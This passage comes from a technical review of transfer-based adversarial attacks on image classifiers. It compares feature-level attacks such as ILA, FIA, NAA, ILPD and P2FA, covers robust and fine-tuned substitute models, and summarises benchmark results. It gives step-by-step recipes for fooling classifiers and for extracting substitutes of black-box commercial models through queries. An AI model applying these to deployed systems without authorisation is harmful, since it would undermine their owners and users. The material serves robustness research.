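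The random guides test the opposite case. At 8/255, they moved the features further than I-FGSM did, with an average length of 2,078 against 1,921, but fooled the victims less often, which is the clearest evidence that distance alone is not enough. At the larger budget, however, a guide fitted to random pixel noise slightly outperformed I-FGSM, though it was still 37 points below ILA++. Moving the features a long way can therefore partly make up for a poor direction when the budget is large enough.

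The attack that is strongest on its own is not necessarily the best guide for ILA. In Li, Guo and Chen's ImageNet tests, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), MI-FGSM succeeded 34.9% of the time on its own and I-FGSM 25.3%. With ILA, I-FGSM did better, at 56.5% against 54.4% for MI-FGSM. Combining steps from different attacks also helped. ILA++ reached 60.4% with steps from I-FGSM, 60.8% with steps from PGD and 62.8% with both.

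### Choosing the layer

An attacker could find the best layer by trying each one on the victim, but a transfer attack does not allow this. Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only the source model. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer, then calculates at every layer $m$ of the source how much further the features moved than in the ordinary attack:

$$\frac{\|F_m(x'') - F_m(x)\|_2}{\|F_m(x') - F_m(x)\|_2}$$

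A ratio of 2 means that ILA moved that layer's features twice as far. Plotting the ratio against $m$ gives one curve for each candidate. The rule is to choose the latest candidate whose curve still has a peak. In a ResNet-18 with candidates numbered 0 to 6, this was layer 4.

With ResNet-18, SENet-18 and DenseNet-121 as sources, the rule picked the layer that was best for every victim. With GoogLeNet it picked layer 9, although layer 3 was best when MI-FGSM supplied the guide. Using layer 9 lowered the result by at most 1.3 points in that case, but by up to 7.3 points when the guide came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, another attack on the output.

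Zhao and colleagues compared the blocks of a ResNet for four attacks (ILA, the Activation Attack and two that weight features by their importance to the class). The middle block, conv3_x, always gave the best transfer, and the last block, conv5_x, was much worse than the earlier ones. They suggest that early layers respond mainly to colours and textures, and that the last block's features are too specific to the network.

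Huang and colleagues explain the pattern differently. They compared how features move in an I-FGSM image and in an image made to fool many networks at once, and found that the two movements became better aligned in later layers. ILA also treats everything after the chosen layer as roughly linear, which is more accurate when fewer layers remain. Both effects favour late layers. Near the output, however, the source's decision boundary becomes almost exactly linear, while the boundary that other networks share probably is not, so a guide that suits the source works less well on the victim networks.

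To test this last point, they made two versions of a ResNet-18 with three linear layers added near the end. One version had non-linear activations after the added layers, and the other did not. ILA's performance dropped less towards the output in the version with activations. Both versions have the same number of added layers, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. The experiment supports the linearity account, but it does not rule out that the last layers are also more specific to one network.

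The best layer seems to depend more on the source than on the victim. When Inkawhich and colleagues plotted attack success against layer depth, the curves had the same shape for different victims, so a rule based only on the source can work, at least between CNNs. ILA can also improve transfer with a poorly chosen layer. Li, Guo and Chen tried the first 13 layers of a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, and even the worst transferred better than I-FGSM without a second stage.

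## Weighting the features that decide the class

ILA and ILA++ first run an ordinary attack, which gives them a direction in which to move the features. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) gets its direction from the clean image. It estimates how strongly each hidden feature supports the true class, then lowers the features that support it and raises those that count against it. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks based on feature distance transfer less well because they also distort features that only the source model relies on.

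### How FIA sets its weights

An obvious measure of a feature's importance is the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to that feature. If the gradient is positive, raising the feature raises the logit. On a single image, however, these gradients are noisy, with large values in regions away from the object. FIA averages the noise out:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and black out each pixel of each copy with a probability of 0.3.
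2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at the chosen layer $l$.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide by the length of the sum. This gives one weight $w_j$ for each feature $j$.
4. Keep the weights fixed and use MI-FGSM to minimise the weighted sum of the adversarial image's features:

$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_j w_j\, F_{l,j}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

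The masking removes fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture. Features that respond to the object should therefore have similar gradients in every copy, while the gradients of other features fluctuate. For example, a feature with gradients of 2, 2 and 2 in three copies has an average of 2, while a feature with gradients of 4, −3 and −1 has an average of 0, although it looked twice as important in the first copy.

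Suppose the layer has three features with the values (1, 1, 5) and the weights are (2, −1, 0). The weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 1. Lowering the first feature to 0 and raising the second to 2 brings the sum down to −2. Changing the third feature has no effect on the sum, however large the feature is, because its weight is 0. An attack that maximizes feature distance would favor the third feature instead, because cutting it from 5 to 0 moves the features by 5, while the change to the first two moves them by only 1.4.

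Minimising FIA's objective is the same as running ILA's second stage with $-w$ as the guide. Subtracting the clean image's weighted sum, which is constant, turns the objective into the dot product of $w$ with the change in features from the clean image.

### FIA's original results

Wang, Guo and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images on each of four CNNs, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates in per cent on the six other ordinary CNNs. The strongest competing method combined random resizing and padding with a patch-wise attack. When a change to a pixel would exceed the budget, the patch-wise attack spreads the excess to neighbouring pixels.

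| Source model | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | Patch-wise with resizing | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 61.5 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 91.1 | 96.0 |

FIA is well ahead of the unweighted feature attacks with every source. Its lead over the patch-wise combination ranges from 12 or 13 points with Inception-v3 to less than 2 with ResNet-152. VGG-16 is the best source, which Wang, Guo and colleagues put down to its simplicity, since a larger network offers more solutions that work only on itself. But VGG-16 is also the best source for MI-FGSM, so this is not an advantage of FIA in particular. (NRDM does worse than MI-FGSM with VGG-16 here, though it did better in the test by Naseer and colleagues, where it ran for 100 steps.)

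FIA had a higher average success rate than MI-FGSM against five adversarially trained CNNs. The rate rose from 15.9% to 43.8% when the source was Inception-v3, and from 59.8% to 83.3% when it was VGG-16. The researchers lowered the masking probability to 0.1 for these victims because 0.3 worked less well. They also chose the layer to attack by comparing results for a few middle layers. An attacker who does not know the kind of victim model could not tune the masking this way.

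An unknown part of the gain comes from extra computation. FIA computes 30 gradients, one for each masked copy, before its ten steps begin, so it computes about four times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. A fairer comparison would be with an attack that averages over several randomly resized copies at each step. The researchers isolated the benefit of averaging by running FIA with the plain gradient of the clean image as the weights. The averaged weights did much better in every case, so the masking is essential to FIA's success.

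### NAA: attribution along a path

A gradient can be a poor measure of importance even when it is not noisy. Suppose the score for the true class rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stops changing. If the feature's value is 5, the gradient is zero, yet the whole score depends on the feature. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this problem, called saturation, its main objection to FIA. Its Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) measures how much each feature contributes to the score as the image goes from black to full brightness.

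Let $s(x)$ be the source model's score for the true class and $z_j(x)$ the value of feature $j$ at the chosen layer. The path consists of the images $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the clean image). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the score is the integral of its rate of change along the path. The chain rule then splits that rate into one part for each feature:

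$$s(x) - s(0) = \sum_j A_j, \qquad A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}(\alpha x)\; \frac{d z_j(\alpha x)}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

$A_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$. The attributions add up to the whole change in the score, which is roughly $s(x)$ because a black image gives the true class a score near zero.

The second factor in the integral is the rate at which the feature itself changes along the path. Zhang, Wu and colleagues calculate it from the gradient of each feature with respect to the pixels, which would take nearly a million gradient computations for every image on the path. They avoid this by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages:

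$$A_j \approx \big(z_j(x) - z_j(0)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}\Big(\frac{m}{n}x\Big)$$

This needs only one gradient per image on the path, and the experiments used $n = 30$. In the saturation example, suppose the feature grows steadily from 0 to 5. Its gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average gradient is 0.2. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 5 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

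The approximation is exact here because the feature grows at a constant rate. If a feature grew mainly where the score was most sensitive to it, the approximation would underestimate the attribution. Zhang, Wu and colleagues justify their assumption by treating the layers before and after the chosen one as independent, but both factors depend on the same image, so they could easily vary together. The saving in computation is also a weak reason, because the change in a feature between two neighbouring images on the path is the difference between its two values, which requires no gradients. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also suggest that ignoring the covariance helps transfer by reducing overfitting to the source, but they do not test this in their ablations.

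The attack then minimises the sum of the attributions, with the average gradients held fixed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried giving negative attributions more or less influence than positive ones, and emphasising large or small values, but treating them all equally worked best. In that version, NAA's objective has the same form as FIA's, and the two attacks differ only in the images they use to compute the weights. FIA blacks out random pixels, while NAA dims the whole picture.

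The experiments used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of MI-FGSM. The table gives average success rates (%) on the three other ordinary CNNs and on five adversarially trained ones.

| Source model | Ordinary: MI-FGSM | Ordinary: FIA | Ordinary: NAA | Adv. trained: MI-FGSM | Adv. trained: FIA | Adv. trained: NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.9 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 16.6 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
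| Inception-v4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 22.9 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 22.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 |

Changing the weights added 2 to 4 points on ordinary CNNs and 7 to 13 on adversarially trained ones. The second gain may be somewhat overstated, because FIA reached 43.8% from Inception-v3 on the same five victims in its own paper, against 39.4% here. Using the higher figure would cut NAA's lead from 12 points to about 8.

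### ILPD: keeping to the guide's direction

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found that attacks which maximise feature movement along a fixed guide lose strength because they accept a worse direction to gain length. In a CIFAR-10 test, ILA's feature movement had a cosine of about 0.90 with its guide, and a shorter movement exactly along the guide would have done more damage to the victim model. However, the pixel budget might not allow that movement, so requiring the movement to follow the guide exactly is not a solution.

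Their attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), finds the direction and the length together. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after the chosen one. The attack maximises

$$L\Big(g\big(F_l(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(F_l(x') - F_l(x))\big),\; y\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The later layers receive a shrunken version of the feature movement. With $\gamma = 2$, a movement of (6, 8) reaches them as (3, 4), and the attack looks for an image whose (3, 4) already raises the loss. The victim then gets the full perturbation, which on the source model moves the features twice as far in exactly the same direction. A longer movement does not guarantee a higher loss, because the later layers are not linear, so $\gamma$ cannot grow indefinitely.

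ILPD also recomputes feature importance at every step. At $\gamma = 1$, it is an ordinary attack on the output and measures importance at the current adversarial features. As $\gamma$ grows, it measures importance closer to the clean features, where FIA and NAA take their gradients.

Li and colleagues compared the attacks on 13 ImageNet networks, with a ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. ILPD averaged 57.1%, against 47.0% for ILA++, 46.4% for NAA and 28.6% for MI-FGSM. They tuned $\gamma$ on the same networks, which favours ILPD, but every value above 1 they tried improved on the ordinary attack. The choice of layer matters less for ILPD than for other feature attacks, and attacking even the first layer of the ResNet-50 gave 53.1%, more than any rival attack.

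### BFA and P2FA: revising the weights and the features

FIA's weights still come from the source model, and averaging over masked copies may not remove everything specific to it. Wang and colleagues, who include the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) in their 2026 benchmark, report that it calculates its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack. These weights are meant to suppress features specific to the source model and strengthen those likely to matter to other networks. BFA also changes FIA's objective to treat positive and negative contributions differently, whereas Zhang, Wu and colleagues had found that equal treatment worked best for NAA.

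Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that earlier attacks using these weights change the pixels many times but essentially take a single step in feature space, along the direction of importance. For FIA, this is because the objective is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the steepest direction in feature space is the same at every step, wherever the features have moved. In the three-feature example, the network might start to rely on the third feature once the first has gone, but the third would still not count in FIA's objective because its weight would still be 0.

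P2FA therefore changes the features directly, taking several steps guided by their importance. It then searches for pixel changes that reproduce the altered features.

### Attacking one channel at a time

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) works with generators, which are networks trained to turn any clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The generator from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* learns to maximise the feature distance at a middle layer. Nakka and Alahi examined its effect on the 512 channels of a VGG-16 layer and found that one channel changed greatly, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 barely changed. The most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added much the same circular pattern to every image.

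Nakka and Alahi's method, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains a separate generator for each channel, which they call a neuron. (NAA uses "neuron" for a single value in a feature map.) Each generator maximises the change in its own channel alone. Training all 512 generators in full would have taken too much computation, so they first trained each for 15 minutes on about 3% of the ImageNet training images. They ranked these generators by their results on a DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 fully.

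The table gives average fooling rates (the percentage of images whose predicted class changes) at a perturbation budget of 10/255. In the last two columns, an attack counts as successful if any one of the images fools the model.

| Victims | Best earlier generator | NAT, one image | NAT, 10 images | NAT, 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 CNNs | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
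| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

The one-image column is the fair comparison because the earlier generators had only one attempt. In that column, NAT's advantage is large on CNNs and hybrids but uneven on transformers. Its fooling rates on the two plain ViTs were 18.0% and 18.1%, slightly lower than those of the best earlier generator. The DenseNet-121 used for the ranking is also one of the 16 CNN victims, but this probably matters little, since ranking the channels on VGG-16 itself lowered the 40-image rates by only about 2 points or less.

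### The family in one benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested FIA, NAA and their successors except NAT on a ResNet-50 source, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. It also includes three attacks that mainly change how the weights are computed. RPA masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, FMAA updates FIA's weights during the attack, and DANAA replaces NAA's straight path from a black image with a curved one. The table gives mean success rates (%) calculated from the results for individual victims. For some attacks, these means differ by up to about 2 points from the averages stated in the benchmark.

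| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences | Twelve victims | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| DANAA | 79.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 |
| FMAA | 71.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 | 40.6 |
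| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 41.0 |
| ILA | 55.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 38.3 |

BFA and P2FA are about 30 points ahead of FIA. BFA is ahead of P2FA overall, but its lead comes entirely from the ViT, another transformer called PiT, and the denoising defence HGD. On the other nine victims taken together, P2FA is slightly ahead.

RPA beats FIA by 21 points, and the two differ mainly in the shape of their masks. The weights therefore matter a great deal, though RPA may also use more computation.

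NAA's low position in the benchmark is suspicious. It fooled its own source model only 84.7% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% in its original experiments. In tests by Li and colleagues, also with a ResNet-50 source, NAA fooled a VGG-19 83.0% of the time and MI-FGSM 54.3%. The benchmark's budget was twice as large, yet NAA reached only 61.6% on the similar VGG-16, and MI-FGSM 57.9%. Li and colleagues ran the attacks for 100 steps, which may explain part of the difference, but NAA's original experiments used only ten. An unsuitable layer or setting for this source seems more likely than a weakness in the idea. FIA and NAA are too close to rank anyway, because FIA is ahead only when the source model is included.

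### Does importance carry over to another network?

These attacks transfer only if a pixel change that weakens the source model's important features also weakens whatever the victim model uses to recognise the object. The feature weights cannot be applied directly to the victim, because separately trained networks order their channels differently and different architectures have different numbers of features.

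Wang, Guo and colleagues claim that feature importance is consistent across networks because it follows the object in the picture. They illustrate this with heat maps in which an adversarial image shifts the focus of both the source and victim networks away from the object. Such maps show which part of an image a network relies on, but two networks can rely on different features of the same dog.

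Li and colleagues came closer to a direct test. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is the product of how the pixels affect the features and how the features affect the loss. The second factor is the importance of the features. In each of ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they attacked one network while replacing part of its second factor with the other's, either the pattern of active units in the later layers or the gradient of the loss at the logits. Each replacement improved transfer substantially, so differences in feature importance can limit transfer even between networks with the same architecture.

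They also found that the two networks' pixel gradients became less and less alike after the first few steps. The source usually misclassifies the image before the victim does, so their predictions diverge, and so do the gradients that depend on them. Both networks normally classify the clean image correctly, which is a good reason to measure importance at or near it, as FIA, NAA and ILPD do. But that measurement becomes less accurate as the attack changes the features, a problem P2FA addresses.

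The benchmark suggests that how well feature importance transfers between architectures depends on how an attack measures it. FIA's weights improve on MI-FGSM by 9.5 points on the CNNs, but by only 2 on the transformers and almost nothing on the defences. BFA, using the same ResNet-50 source, fooled the transformers 73.5% of the time, so importance in a ResNet-50 very likely has some bearing on transformers. NAT's results also show partial agreement across victims, since one of its 40 generators was the best against 23 of the 41, while the best generator for the other 18 varied.

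All of this concerns untargeted attacks. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that FIA and RPA are much less effective when they must make the victim model predict one chosen class. Their weights identify the evidence for the true class, and removing that evidence does not determine which class the victim predicts instead.

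## Training or retraining a substitute model

Most of the ensemble and intermediate-layer attacks above use source models that someone else trained to classify images accurately. But an accurate classifier is not necessarily a good source. Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version tuned for transfer, which had smoother activation functions and reweighted skip connections (the links that carry a layer's input past the layer). The ordinary network classified every clean test image correctly and the tuned one only 34.9%, yet attacks made on the tuned network fooled a DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time, against 79.6% for the ordinary one.

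An attacker may therefore gain by training a substitute model. There are three main approaches, and they assume different access.

| Approach | Access to the victim | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on the victim's answers | Its output for any image the attacker submits | A few images, or a network that generates them |
| Retrain an available network | None | Labelled images, usually the victim's own training set |
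| Draw many models from one network or training run | None | Labelled images, except where the method only randomises a finished network |

### Learning from the victim's answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the label that the victim gives to each submitted image. The attacker collects labels for a small set of images and trains a substitute on them. Each image then yields a new one:

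$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x F_{\hat y}(x))$$

Here $F_{\hat y}$ is the substitute's output for the label $\hat y$ that the victim gave to $x$. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the victim's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. The attacker adds the labeled images to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

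The substitute doesn't need to match the victim's architecture or accuracy, as long as its decision boundaries are similar enough for attacks to transfer. In the original experiments, three commercially hosted classifiers misclassified 84.24%, 88.94% and 96.19% of the adversarial images. These results are mainly of historical interest because the images were small handwritten digits in ten classes, and the perturbations were much larger than those now allowed for photographs.

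Later methods don't need the starting images. In *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021), a generator network makes synthetic images on which the substitute and the victim disagree. The substitute and the generator are trained alternately, the substitute to match the victim's outputs and the generator to produce new disagreements. These methods rely on queries to the victim instead of existing data. Truong and colleagues needed 20 million queries to train a substitute that reached 92% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

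### Adversarially trained sources

An attacker who cannot query the victim can still retrain a public network to supply more useful gradients. One way is adversarial training, which normally serves as a defence. It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation within a training budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly.

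Suppose a network can recognise zebras by their stripes, which change pixel values by 60/255, and by a faint texture, which changes them by 3/255. A perturbation of 2/255 only weakens the texture, but one of 8/255 can reverse it, so a network trained against perturbations of that size has to rely on the stripes. Attacks on a robust network therefore have to disturb patterns that survive small pixel changes, and other networks are more likely to use those patterns too.

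*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) recommends a source network that is only slightly robust. Such a source substantially improved targeted transfer, even between CNNs and transformers. The paper's robust feature-guided attack (RFA) uses this kind of source.

Zhao and colleagues tested RFA with two ResNet-50s. The weakly robust one was trained on perturbations with an $L_2$ norm (overall length) of at most 0.1, and the strongly robust one on perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives success rates, in per cent, against ordinary victim models.

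| Source | Attack budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16/255 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Weakly robust | 16/255 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| Strongly robust | 16/255 | 77.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| Weakly robust | 8/255 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 73.1 | 41.6 |
| Strongly robust | 8/255 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

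The weakly robust source beats the ordinary one in every case, by 19 to 46 points. The strongly robust source also does better than the ordinary one on Inception-v3 and the ViT, but on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 it is slightly worse at the larger budget and about 31 points worse at the smaller one.

The order of the source models changes when the victim is robust. Attacks from the ordinary source fooled an adversarially trained network 22.1% of the time at 16/255, but that network already misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, so the attack did not raise its error rate. The weakly robust source reached only 24.8%, and the strongly robust one reached 62.0%.

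### Robust networks as better attackers

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report a more general advantage for robust sources. They adversarially trained 36 CNNs and ViTs with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Testing every pairing would have taken too much compute, so they used four small architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) as sources and eight larger networks as victims. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of every source and victim.

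The attack had a budget of 16/255 and combined momentum with gradients averaged over progressively brighter copies of the image, similar to the path NAA uses. The table gives average victim accuracy (%) on 2,000 images, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

| Victims | Clean images | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

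Robust sources did better against both kinds of victim, by 35 points on robust victims and 6 on ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues describe robust networks as especially vulnerable to one another, an impression that comes partly from these networks' lower starting accuracy. Attacks from robust sources lowered accuracy by about 51 or 52 points in both groups of victims, which was about 80% of the images the robust victims originally got right and 66% for the ordinary victims.

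The advantage on ordinary victims was also uneven. The ordinary version of the source did better in 5 of the 32 pairings, and three of those paired a network with a larger relative (DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base). Close relatives may share fine details that adversarial training removes. The advantage was much larger when the three CNN sources attacked the ordinary ViT-Base. Adversarially training those sources lowered the victim's average accuracy from 52.4% to 34.7%, a drop of 17.7 points compared with 6 overall.

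Awad and colleagues attribute the results to the image features each network relies on. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relies on feather texture and patches of background. A few such pictures cannot establish that this difference causes the results. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, also found that attacks transfer better between networks trained in the same way, which they attribute to the networks' attention to the same image frequencies.

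### How much robustness is too much?

The finding that robust sources transfer better may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' poor results for strong robustness. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255. Zhao and colleagues' strongly robust source was trained with a budget of 8/255, and they used attack budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. A network trained to withstand 8/255 will still classify many images correctly after an attack of that size, so the attack often fails even on the source.

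The zebra example suggests another reason. A strongly robust source does not use the faint texture, so its gradient does not point toward changing it. An ordinary victim still uses the texture, so disturbing it would have been an easy way to fool that model. With mild adversarial training, the source loses its sensitivity only to the faintest patterns, which may be the ones most specific to a single network.

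Zhao and colleagues' weak and strong sources were trained with budgets in different norms, so comparing them does not test this account cleanly. The strongly robust source provides better evidence because it was tested at two attack budgets in the same norm. Its deficit on DenseNet-121 grew from 2 points to 31 when the attack budget fell to the level of the training budget. However, the strong source beat the weak one on the ViT at 16/255, so the best degree of robustness depends on the victim as well as the training budget.

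The optimisation back-end also matters. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, switching from an ordinary ResNet-50 to RFA's source lowered average victim accuracy from 87.8% to 47.5% with I-FGSM. With a stronger back-end that combined momentum and four random transformations, RFA's source was less effective than the ordinary one, leaving victim accuracy at 43.0% rather than 35.7%. Like RFA's source, random transformations favour perturbations that survive small changes, so their benefits may partly overlap. At the attack budget of 8/255, the robust source's resistance to the attack may then have outweighed any remaining benefit.

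### DRA: pointing the gradient away from the data

The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA), which Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes a source model so that changing an image to raise the model's loss also moves the image away from typical images of its class. Any network trained on similar data has seen few such images, so it is more likely to misclassify them.

Let $p(x|y)$ be the density of real images of class $y$ and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the source's probability for that class. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, DRA minimises the classification loss together with the distance between two gradients:

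$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y|x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_x \log p(x|y)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

In a simple example, each image is a single pixel, and the pixel values for one class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of the log density at $x$ is then $-x$. At $x = 2$ it is $-2$, which points towards the mean. If the source model's gradient matches this one, an attack that lowers the probability of the class moves the pixel in the opposite direction, towards 3, where images of that class are rarer.

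Nobody knows the true density of photographs, but the training objective doesn't require it. Integration by parts turns the expected squared distance into a constant plus

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|_2^2 + 2\,\nabla_x \cdot s\big], \qquad s = \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

This contains only the source's own gradient and its derivatives, averaged over training images.

The gradient that DRA aims for is not the gradient of an ideal classifier. By Bayes' rule, the two differ by a term for how common the image is overall:

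$$\nabla_x \log p(y|x) = \nabla_x \log p(x|y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Where only one class is plausible, an ideal classifier gives that class a probability close to 1, and its gradient nearly vanishes. DRA's target still points towards typical images of the class. Fine-tuning therefore makes the network a somewhat less faithful classifier, but provides a useful attack direction on images that it classifies confidently.

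DRA can be strong in independent tests, but its performance depends on the conditions. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it did about as well as RFA when both used I-FGSM. With the stronger back-end, both did worse than an ordinary source model. Zheng and colleagues list DRA among the attacks that need a larger perturbation budget to stay effective.

### Many models from one network

RFA and DRA each produce one improved source model. Other methods derive a set of source models from a single network, which avoids training several networks separately.

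Ghost Networks, from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), need no training at all. They apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero, throughout a finished network. In networks with skip connections, they multiply each skipped input by a random factor close to 1:

$$z_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, z_l + F_l(z_l)$$

Here $z_l$ is the input to block $l$ and $F_l$ is what the block computes from it. Each random draw gives a slightly different network, called a ghost. An attack that uses a new ghost at each step computes no more gradients than an attack on the original network.

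In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Ghost Networks had success rates of 77.4% on VGG-16, 70.6% on MobileNet-v2 and 51.6% on Inception-v3, compared with 57.9%, 53.4% and 37.4% for MI-FGSM using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods like Ghost Networks trail other ensembles because the ghosts are too alike. The comparison with other ensembles is probably uneven, though. According to the table's caption, every ensemble attack used four source CNNs, but Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and the other three far less often, so the ghosts were very likely all made from ResNet-50.

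In *LGV* (Large Geometric Vicinity), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) obtain more varied models by training a finished network for a few more epochs (passes through the training data). They use a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving through a broad region where the network still classifies well instead of settling at one point. The method saves the weights at intervals and attacks the saved models one at a time in random order. The paper reports that LGV alone beat four established image transformations, and all combinations of them, by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, LGV lowered average victim accuracy by 13 points with I-FGSM and by about 4 with the stronger back-end. Its gain with I-FGSM is smaller than RFA's, but part of it remains with the stronger back-end.

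Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and the Bayesian posterior describes how plausible each setting is. MoreBayesian, also called MBA, draws several networks from an approximation to this distribution and averages their losses, as an ordinary ensemble attack can. A single fine-tuning run is enough to fit the approximation, and drawing more networks from it takes almost no extra computation. The networks all share one architecture, though, so the average covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the victim's design. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), which presents the method, reports average success on ImageNet roughly 19 percentage points higher than the best earlier methods. MoreBayesian was also the strongest retraining method in the benchmark by Li and colleagues once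 they used the stronger back-end.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

A network already passes through many states during its first training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) save these states as checkpoints and use them as an ensemble. They argue that a network first learns patterns that any solution to the task needs and later picks up details specific to its training images and architecture. Checkpoints from before this overfitting should then be better sources than the finished network.

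Their measure of overfitting is the gap $g_t$ between a checkpoint's accuracy on the training images and on held-out validation images. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a network for 100 epochs and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final level.
3. Give each checkpoint an importance of $e^{-k g_t}$, divided by the total over all checkpoints, with $k = 1$.
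4. Keep the most important checkpoints until their importance adds up to 98%.
5. Average the gradients of the chosen checkpoints at every step of I-FGSM.

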